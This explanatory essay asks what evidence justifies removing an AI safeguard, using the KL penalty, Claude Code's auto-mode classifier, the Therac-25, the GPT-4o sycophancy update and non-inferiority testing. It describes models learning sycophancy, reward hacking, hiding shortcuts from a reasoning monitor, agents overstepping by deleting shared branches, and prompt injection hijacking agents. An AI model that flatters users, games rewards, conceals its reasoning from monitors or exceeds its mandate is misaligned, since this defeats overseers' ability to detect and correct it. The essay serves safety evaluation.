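# What evidence justifies removing an AI safeguard after a new alignment method tests well

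## What it means to say a method makes a safeguard unnecessary

An AI safeguard is any part of a system's training or deployment meant to prevent or catch harmful behaviour. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, normally run several safeguards at once, and each one uses resources. An alignment method is a technique for making a model behave as its developers intend. When a new one tests well, somebody often proposes removing an older safeguard to save those resources. That proposal depends on a removal claim, the claim that the new method makes an existing safeguard unnecessary, so developers can drop it without making the system less safe.

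Most of these safeguards are one of four kinds. A regularizer is a term in the training objective that discourages some kinds of change in the model, for instance by penalizing it for drifting from the way it wrote at the start. A filter blocks text passing between the user and the model, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. A monitor checks what the model does and alerts people to problems. For example, a bank that lets an AI agent handle payments might have a second program read the agent's log and alert staff if the agent tries to turn the logging off. Human approval means that a person must agree before the model acts, as when a coding assistant asks the programmer before deleting a folder. These categories overlap, since a monitor that can block an action is in effect a filter on actions.

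### Why developers stack safeguards

Stacking layers in this way is called defence in depth, and other dangerous industries adopted it long before AI developers did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in *Defense in depth* as building several independent and redundant layers so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust.

The usual picture of the idea comes from *Human error*, by the psychologist James Reason (2000), which compares the defences of high-technology systems to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Every slice has holes, but the next slice normally stops a hazard that gets through one. Harm follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

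Reason added that the holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A test of a safeguard can therefore find only the holes that exist on the day of the test. He also wrote of "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers and managers create through their decisions and that may lie dormant for years before a local trigger exposes them. Removing a safeguard can be such a decision. Probably nothing will happen the day after the removal, because the remaining safeguards still stop most hazards, so a quiet month is weak evidence that the removed safeguard was unnecessary.

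In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail on the same cases, the chance is one in ten, which is worse than with the single technique. Dung and Mai contrast this layered approach, defence in depth, with what they call the unitary model, in which developers look for one extremely dependable technique. They doubt that any single technique can protect well enough against catastrophic risks. Developers who remove a layer because a new method looks excellent move back towards the unitary model.

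### Why developers want fewer of them

Layers of safeguards have drawbacks. A filter or monitor is often another model that someone has to pay to run. Approval steps cause delay. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the AI company Anthropic calls its practice of asking before every file write and command a safe default, but concedes that it prevents programmers from starting a large task and walking away. Filters also block harmless requests, such as toxicology questions from a student revising for an exam. A regularizer that keeps a model close to its starting point limits how much the model can learn.

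Dung and Mai call costs of this kind a "safety tax" and point out that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it. Their extreme example is a ban on building anything more capable than the AI of 2010, which would be very safe but which hardly anyone would follow.

A burdensome safeguard may already have stopped working, which is a better argument for removing it than the burden itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. The approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved. Taken with the sessions that skip the prompts, however, it suggests that human approval protects users much less in practice than on paper. If so, developers lose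 less by removing it than they might fear, though they have to measure how much less. A less irritating replacement may even keep some users from switching off every protection.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that must never help anyone make poisons. Its old safeguard is a filter that looks for the names of dangerous chemicals. A research team develops a new training method that teaches the model to recognize such requests by their meaning and refuse them. Testers send the same 1,000 harmful requests to the model with only the filter and to the model with only the new training. The filter stops 800 and the new training stops 900.

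A safeguard's miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Here the filter's miss rate is 20% and the new training's is 10%. Without any safeguard, the chatbot would have answered all 1,000 requests, so the team can truthfully claim that its method works, and that it works better than the filter. The team then proposes to switch the filter off. To justify this, it needs to support the removal claim that the chatbot is as safe with the new training alone as with both.

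Neither test shows whether the filter is unnecessary. That depends on how many of the 100 requests that get past the new training the filter would have stopped. If most of them are in languages that the training data barely covered, the filter might still catch 90, because chemical names look much the same in Finnish as in English.

| Safeguards in use | Harmful requests answered, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
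| None | 1,000 |
| Old filter alone | 200 |
| New training alone | 100 |
| Both | 10 |

The new method works better than the old filter, but switching the filter off still raises the chatbot's harmful answers on this test from 10 to 100.

If the filter had caught none of the 100, the last row would also be 100, and the filter would add nothing, at least on these requests. The miss rates would still be 20% and 10%. Those rates are compatible with any number from 0 to 100 in the last row, so comparing the new method with the old safeguard cannot settle whether the safeguard can be removed, however large the difference between them, and the two have to be tested together.

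For safeguards that work as filters, the removal claim is the most demanding of the three. If the filter stops nothing that the new training misses, the new training must be at least as good as the filter. But the new training can be at least as good overall and still miss things the filter would stop. Safeguards that act during training are harder to assess because they can interfere with each other. A regularizer may keep a model from learning the behaviour that a new method tries to teach. The model then does worse with both than with the new method alone, and removing the regularizer improves safety. That is a good reason to remove it, but showing that it applies also requires a training run with both.

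The requests in the example come from a fixed list, while real attackers change their approach until something works. The usual measure for such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If an attacker tries 1,000 times to get a usable recipe and succeeds 8 times, the rate is 0.8%. This rate often describes a whole system, whereas a miss rate describes one safeguard. If the filter misses a request but the model refuses it, the filter has failed but so has the attack. A low attack success rate for the whole system is therefore little evidence of which layer stopped the attacks.

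### The KL penalty

One safeguard that developers have already removed is the KL penalty, a regularizer for reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model produces answers, receives a score called a reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so a model can learn to score well without doing what they intended, which is called reward hacking. The KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are.

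From 2025 on, some researchers dropped the penalty. A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong left it out of *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length about mathematics. The team argued that the restriction "is not necessary" because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaced the learned model that usually supplies the reward with a fixed rule for checking final answers, which removes part of the risk the penalty guarded against. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also left out the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training. They propose gradient regularization as a possible complete replacement, based on experiments that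 mainly compare using only the new method with using only the penalty. They also warn that users who rely too heavily on the new method may miss other kinds of reward hacking.

Researchers still disagree about the penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work on both sides, including findings that a carefully designed penalty helps both reasoning and stability. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty a second purpose, preserving abilities the model already had, and proposes narrowing it so that it interferes less with learning. A new method could therefore end reward hacking without preserving those abilities.

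### Auto mode in Claude Code

The other removal is more recent and affects more people. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. By default, it used to ask for approval before running most commands or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a model that here sorts actions into "allow" and "block", makes those decisions instead of the user. Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional research preview and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Later versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*.

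The classifier reviews only some of the agent's actions, chiefly shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder. The user's own rules for what to allow or deny generally apply first, and most file reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deploying to production and deleting cloud storage in bulk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, followed by slower reasoning about whatever that check flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the contents of the files and web pages that the agent has read. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, so that they cannot influence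 the classifier to make a bad decision.

Those contents matter because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent, which is called prompt injection. A separate probe scans incoming material for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads it. The classifier is tuned mainly to catch honest mistakes and what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In an interactive session, the agent goes back to asking the human for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total.

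Auto mode is a classifier that sorts the actions an agent's model proposes, without changing the model itself. The same reasoning applies to it as to a training method, because a claim that an old safeguard can be removed compares the system with and without that safeguard. This comparison works the same way whether the new layer acts during training or just before a command runs.

Anthropic bases its case for the change on comparisons between auto mode and manual review, and reports that auto mode did as well or better on every measure. That supports the claim that the new safeguard beats the old one as people actually use it. But Anthropic had earlier called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt with care, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Showing that manual review is unnecessary would require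 testing a further condition, in which the classifier screens each action and a person then reviews the actions it allows. The results would still be hard to interpret, because people may pay less attention when they know a classifier has already screened an action.

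## Past removals that exposed hidden failures

An old safeguard may be catching faults that nobody knows about. Three documented cases are relevant to this risk: a radiation therapy machine in the 1980s, an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and a training run that Google described in October 2026. In all three, the measurements available at the time looked good. The harm ranged from none to several deaths.

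### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a medical accelerator that destroyed shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones by turning the beam into X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains why having two modes was dangerous. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, because a filter in its path absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired at X-ray strength while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

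Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this with interlocks, hardware devices that stop the beam unless everything is in position. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Its hardware could work without a computer, which was added only for convenience. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25, it relied on computer control from the outset and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. Leveson and Turner saw this as part of a trend of companies deciding that hardware backups were not worth the expense or trusting software more. The removal of a safeguard is easier to overlook when it is left out of a new model, as AECL did with the interlocks, than when it is taken off a working machine.

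AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 used a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours but, when questioned, explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

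Only eleven of the machines existed, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. A woman in Marietta, Georgia, lost a breast and the use of her arm. A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, died of cancer a few months later, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement. A woman in Yakima, Washington, needed skin grafts. Two men in Tyler died from their overdoses in 1986. A second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April 1987 from complications related to his overdose.

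Investigators understand the Tyler accidents best. On 21 March 1986 the operator there, who had become a fast typist, entered "x" for X-ray out of habit, saw that the patient needed electrons, moved the cursor up to change the entry to "e", and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within 8 seconds. The machine took about that long to set its magnets, and a programming error made the software miss changes during most of that time. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which nothing at the clinic properly explained, and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed and the beam came on again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and later simulations put the actual dose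 at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly told the clinic that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died within three weeks. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then practised with her until he could trigger the fault at will, and found that it depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. Testers who enter data slowly and carefully would probably never have found it.

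The Therac-20 had the same error. At the University of Chicago, where students learned on one, fuses and breakers had been tripping since the centre acquired the machine, sometimes three times a week when a new class started and then not at all for months. Nobody connected this with a danger to patients until after the Tyler accidents, when the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing entries, and then to the error. Leveson and Turner called the error "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20, because the protective circuits kept the beam off. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its own quality assurance manager knowing. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that nobody can judge whether software is safe without considering the system it runs in.

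AECL also resisted proposals to put protection back. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation protection bureau requested one, but AECL did not install it at the time. When the first Yakima patient developed burns, the staff did not believe she had received an overdose, partly because of AECL's claimed improvement. In 1986, after five of the six overdoses had happened, AECL said that an interlock a Vancouver clinic had added to its machine was redundant, in effect claiming that it could be removed.

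The sixth Therac-25 accident came from a different programming error, so correcting the one behind the Tyler deaths would not have prevented it. The design changes after the 1987 recall included hardware safeguards against software errors in general. Unlike corrections to known errors, a hardware barrier can stop the effects of errors that nobody has found yet.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI weakened a safeguard in the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The safeguard was the primary reward signal, which, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers.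 The signal presumably had other purposes too, but it counts as a safeguard because it prevented a harmful behaviour.

OpenAI made several changes to help the model use feedback, memory and recent data better, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI removed nothing, but it believes the combined changes reduced the influence of the primary reward signal.

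A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The honest answer still scores half a point higher overall if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer scores a point higher if both are added. Testing each new signal separately would not reveal the problem.

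Before releasing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those from the old version. Both went well, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and it had not told testers to look for it. It released the update despite the testers' concerns.

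The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal had trained the model to optimize. A model that had learned to flatter people for better ratings would likely do well.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for all users, which took about a day.

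Nobody had seen the problem coming because, while the primary signal was strong enough to limit it, sycophancy had apparently never become bad enough for OpenAI to make a test for it a condition of release. There was also no record of how much sycophancy the signal was preventing. A reward signal changes what the model learns, so the model never produces the flattering answers that the signal prevents. Other safeguards that act during training, including the KL penalty, also leave no record of what they prevent.

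The evidence about the cause is weaker here than for the Therac-25. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report a training run that kept the new signals but restored the influence of the old one. Returning to the previous version solved the problem, but because this undid the whole update at once, it did not show how much each change had contributed.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

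Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to make a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading the reasoning can catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs. The method depends on models continuing to reveal misbehaviour in their written reasoning.

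*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally made this safeguard less useful. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty if it stopped mentioning its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that the run was small and that no production model came from it.

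During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The figures below convert these percentages to numbers of hacks for every 100 at the start. They rely on the rough assumption that the number of hacks also rose by 26%.

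| Hacks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, hacks that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while hacks that it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall in suspicious words would then have been a poor measure even of the change in mentioned hacks.

A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning cannot count hacks the model doesn't mention there. Even at the start, the model left out about one hack in nine. To find unmentioned hacks, someone has to examine the solutions, as Google did when it analysed the run afterwards.

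Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty had changed what the model wrote. It is weaker evidence that the penalty affected how much the model hacked, since a model can discover new ways to exploit its reward during training, and hacking might have increased by 26% even without the penalty.

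### Why a clean record can mislead

The Therac-20's interlocks hid a fault by stopping it from doing damage. OpenAI's primary reward signal probably did something similar. In Google's case, by contrast, the safeguard was a way of finding faults, and weakening it made them harder to see. In all three cases, people could easily judge the system by a record that depended on the safeguard. The interlocks were the reason the Therac-20 had hurt nobody, and a count of the model's shortcuts based on its written reasoning was accurate only as long as the shortcuts appeared there.

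Some simple arithmetic shows how little an accident record can reveal. Imagine a radiation machine that chooses a dangerous setting once in every 1,000 treatments, with an interlock that misses one dangerous setting in every 1,000. The rate of injuries is the product of the two:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

With the interlock in place, a hospital that gives 100,000 treatments has about a 90% chance of seeing no injuries if its machine is faulty, and a 100% chance if the machine never chooses a dangerous setting. A clean record therefore hardly helps the hospital tell which machine it has. Without the interlock, the faulty machine would injure about 100 patients in the next 100,000 treatments, and the other would injure none. The lower the interlock's miss rate, the less the number of injuries helps to distinguish the two machines.

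The interlock's trips are much more informative. In this example it would trip about 100 times in 100,000 treatments, as the fuses did in Chicago. Somebody still has to find out why it tripped, because a safeguard can also trip when nothing is wrong. The closest equivalent in Claude Code is the small share of permission prompts that users do not approve. Some of these may be for dangerous commands, and others for harmless ones the user did not want.

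A clean record can also make people less alert to faults. One Therac-25 operator testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Operators who believe this have little reason to treat an unexplained error message as an emergency. Removing a safeguard can therefore allow a hidden fault to cause harm when operators have learned not to look for one.

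### What three failures can and cannot prove

These cases are well known because something went wrong. When a company removes a safeguard and nothing happens, it seldom has a reason to publish an account. Three failures would be a failure rate of 10% if engineers had removed 30 comparable safeguards, but 0.1% if they had removed 3,000. The three case histories would be the same either way, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how likely the next removal is to fail.

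Leveson (2017) writes that in 30 years of investigating software accidents or reading reports on them, she found in every case that a risk assessment had been used to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur. That is a strong reason not to treat such an assessment as proof of safety. But accident reports leave out systems that were assessed and never had an accident, so we can't tell from her experience how often a reassuring assessment is wrong.

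Failures can also go unrecorded, so the bias runs in both directions. Leveson and Turner cite a study by US government auditors that found the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The regulator apparently heard of the Marietta accident only after those in Tyler. The Yakima clinic recorded its first patient's injuries as "cause unknown" and reconsidered only when a second patient was burned a year later. Sycophancy in a chatbot used by millions is hard to miss, but a rare fault in a less popular product might never be traced to the removal of the safeguard that used to prevent it.

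Hindsight can also make a missing safeguard look more important than it was. In the Therac-25's case, the best evidence that the safeguard mattered comes from the Therac-20, which had independent protection. The same software error that killed two men on the Therac-25 only blew fuses on the Therac-20. This is the best answer to the argument that poor engineering caused the accidents and that better software would have made the interlocks unnecessary. That argument has some support, since a single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software with very little documentation, and AECL followed up reports of injuries badly. The two machines also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it isolates the effect of the safeguard better than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o.

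That comparison also shows that a system can have a good safety record while containing a fault that will kill people once a safeguard is removed. One example is enough to prove this, regardless of how often removals fail. Developers therefore cannot justify a removal by a good safety record alone. These cases do not show that developers should keep every safeguard forever, since most old safeguards may not be hiding any faults.

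Research papers tend to have the opposite bias. A team that drops a safeguard and gets good results can publish a new method, as the developers who trained models without the KL penalty did, while a team whose training run goes wrong may put the safeguard back and not report the failure. Incident reports therefore probably overstate the danger of removal, and papers about new methods probably understate it. Averaging the two would not give a reliable failure rate. To get one, developers would have to record every removal when they make it, before they know how it turns out.

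## Writing the claim so that it can be tested

A record of removals is useful only if each entry contains a claim that could turn out to be false. "The new training makes the filter unnecessary" is too vague. It doesn't specify what the filter did, how much extra harm would count against the claim, or which users the claim covers. If the chatbot later tells a Finnish-speaking user how to make a poison, the team can say the claim covered only English speakers.

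Five steps turn such a sentence into a testable claim:

1. List everything the old safeguard does, including effects that nobody designed.
2. Mark which of these functions the new method covers.
3. Name the comparator, the system against which the team will judge the new one.
4. Fix the largest loss of safety the team will accept.
5. State the models, users and uses to which the claim applies.

The team has to set all five before the test, because once it has seen the results, it can usually find a comparator or threshold that makes those results look good.

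### Listing what the safeguard does

Design documents describe what a safeguard was meant to do, but it may do more. The Therac-20's protective circuits were meant to keep the beam off, but they also blew fuses, which led a physicist to the software error. To find functions like that, a team has to look at what the safeguard stops in practice and talk to the people who work with it.

Claude Code's approval prompts can guard against several kinds of failure. In March 2026 Anthropic gave four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further than the user wanted while trying to help, or misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Planted instructions may have hijacked it. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. A person who reads the prompt can refuse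 the action in all four cases. The prompts also have effects that Anthropic did not list.

| What approval prompts do | Does auto mode's classifier do it? |
|---|---|
| Stop actions that exceed the request or rest on a mistake | Yes, this is its main target |
| Stop actions caused by planted instructions | Yes, alongside a separate probe |
| Let the user check edits inside the project folder first | No |
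| Find out whether the user agrees to a particular action | Partly, by inferring it from the user's messages |
| Keep the user informed of what the agent is doing | No |
| Record which actions users refuse | No |

Anthropic's test of the classifier shows why the row about agreement matters. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. A prompt avoids this mistake because the user approves or rejects the action directly.

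The last row is easy to overlook. Anthropic drew some of those 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so the old safeguard supplied some of the test data for its replacement. Once the prompts are gone, there will be no refusals to identify actions that the classifier wrongly allows, and someone will have to find them another way.

A team can still remove a safeguard that has a "no" in the table, but something else must do that job, or the team must explain why it doesn't need doing. For edits inside the project folder, Anthropic relies on version control, which keeps earlier versions of files so that users can review and undo changes. A similar table for the KL penalty would have at least three rows, for reward hacking, stable training and preserving earlier abilities.

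### The safety case as a form for the claim

Engineers in several dangerous industries already present claims like this as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts, which the table applies to the poison chatbot.

| Part | What it contains | Example for removing the filter |
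|---|---|---|
| Objective | The safety requirement | Without the filter, the share of harmful requests that the chatbot answers rises by less than 0.5 percentage points |
| Argument | The claims that together show the objective is met | The new training covers everything the filter did, the test requests resemble real ones, and the graders can recognize a usable recipe |
| Evidence | The facts that support those claims | Tests with and without the filter, and logs of what the filter blocked |
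| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | This version of the model, in the languages tested, for one year |

The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The team that wants to remove a safeguard therefore has the burden of proof. People who want to keep it do not have to show that it is still needed, which would be hard if it has prevented the accidents they would cite as evidence.

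Developers are most likely to skimp on the argument, because good test scores can look like a complete case without one. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must explain why its evidence is relevant and sufficient. In the example, the test scores would be worthless if the graders could not tell a working recipe from a useless one, and writing out the argument exposes the assumption that they can.

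The objective can be comparative. Buhl and colleagues cite self-driving cars, where a common objective is to be at least as safe as a human driver. A claim that a safeguard can be removed is comparative by nature. But meeting a comparative objective may not be enough, because a chatbot can be no more dangerous without its filter than with it and still be too dangerous to release.

Buhl and colleagues ask developers to define the claim's scope by describing the system and its intended use, the assumptions, any excluded uses, and the changes that would require a new case. This last item is especially important when training replaces a filter. A filter that looks for chemical names works in front of any model, but the new training affects only the model that received it. The old claim does not cover the company's next model until the company has repeated the training and testing.

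*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the practice behind it. Its main objection is that engineers in established practice begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired, while the alignment safety cases it criticizes mostly consist of an argument, made at release, that tests have found nothing dangerous. The paper points out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash when tested. It also criticizes a published template that attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument to connect the two.

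In their view, the danger is "paper safety", a document that serves only to rubber-stamp a decision. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25, which gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without explanation, is a fair example.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start by listing hazards, the events that could cause harm. Developers would eliminate those they can and make the others less likely or less severe. Some risk always remains, and a named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Developers would record each hazard, and who is dealing with it, in a hazard log. They would then set out the argument as a diagram that runs from the main goal down to the evidence, with separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment.

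Such a log would make removals much easier to judge, because it would record why each safeguard was installed. A team that starts its safety case only when it proposes the removal has to reconstruct those reasons, perhaps after the people who knew them have left. Naming a risk owner also helps, because a specific person then has to accept the extra risk.

The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who call a safety case a living document and describe how to update it after release. It also rests more on established practice than on measured results. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

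Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply is reasonable in general but weaker for removals, because the people writing the case will often be the people who want the safeguard gone. An independent reviewer helps, and so does a threshold that the writers can't change after the test.

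### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the company improves its training and tests the chatbot again. It sends 1,000 harmful requests to the version with both safeguards and another 1,000 to the version without the filter. The first answers 10 and the second answers 16. The difference is not significant under a standard test, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance nearly one time in four even if the two versions were equally safe. The team correctly reports that removing the filter made no significant difference, but then concludes that the filter is unnecessary, which the result does not justify.

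A significance test assumes that the two versions are equal and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. A small test rarely provides enough data to reject it. Here the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer harmful answers without the filter to 1.6 points more. At the upper end, removing the filter would more than double the rate of harmful answers.

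Medical researchers have often made this mistake. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had failed to find a significant difference. Only 23% used an appropriate test with a margin set in advance.

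The remedy is a non-inferiority trial, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the new treatment is unacceptably worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Researchers first choose a margin, M, the largest loss they will accept. If C is the effect of the current treatment and T that of the new one, the two hypotheses are:

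Unacceptably worse: C − T ≥ M

Not unacceptably worse: C − T < M

The new treatment passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for C − T lies below the margin, M. A margin is necessary because proving two treatments exactly equal would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* points out.

For the chatbot, C is the share of harmful requests stopped with both safeguards, and T is the share stopped without the filter. The team sets M at 0.5 percentage points. The table shows results from the first test and from a hypothetical larger one.

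| | 1,000 requests per version | 20,000 requests per version |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with both safeguards | 10 (1.0%) | 200 (1.0%) |
| Answered without the filter | 16 (1.6%) | 250 (1.25%) |
| 95% interval for the increase, in points | −0.4 to 1.6 | 0.04 to 0.46 |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Increase shown to be below 0.5 points? | No | Yes |

The two methods give opposite answers both times. A team that relied on significance would remove the filter after the small test, which shows very little, and keep it after the large one, which shows that the loss is real but smaller than the agreed limit. The team would also have a reason to run small tests, whereas using a margin makes small tests harder to pass. If the filter added nothing and both versions answered 1% of requests, the team would need about 6,200 requests per version for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin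 would raise this to about 25,000.

The team still has to justify the 0.5. If the chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a year, an increase of 0.5 percentage points means 50 more harmful answers. That might be tolerable if the answers repeat what is in any library, but not if one of them could help somebody kill thousands of people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a more thorough way to convert test results into risk. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a model of real-world misuse turns that estimate into a level of risk, which developers can compare with a limit set beforehand.

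In medicine, the margin often comes from what the old treatment is known to achieve. Trials had shown that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduced deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, or by at least 2.1 on a cautious estimate. For a newer drug, reteplase, to pass the FDA's evaluation, its trial had to show that it preserved at least half of that cautious estimate, meaning that it raised the death rate by no more than 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. The trial showed this, and the FDA approved reteplase.

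Developers should not copy the rule of keeping half the benefit. With both safeguards, the chatbot stops 99% of harmful requests, so a version that kept only half of that protection would answer more than 500 in every 1,000. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) makes the general point that when a treatment has a large effect, losing much of it is not automatically acceptable.

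Several of the agency's other rules also apply here. It strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the trial, because nobody can then show that the results did not influence the choice. Expected advantages, such as convenience, do not justify a wider margin, though proven ones can count in the final decision. So a coding agent should not get a looser safety test because it interrupts its user less often. If no feasible trial could rule out an important loss, researchers should say so instead of choosing a margin they can meet. This may be the case for a filter on the most dangerous requests.

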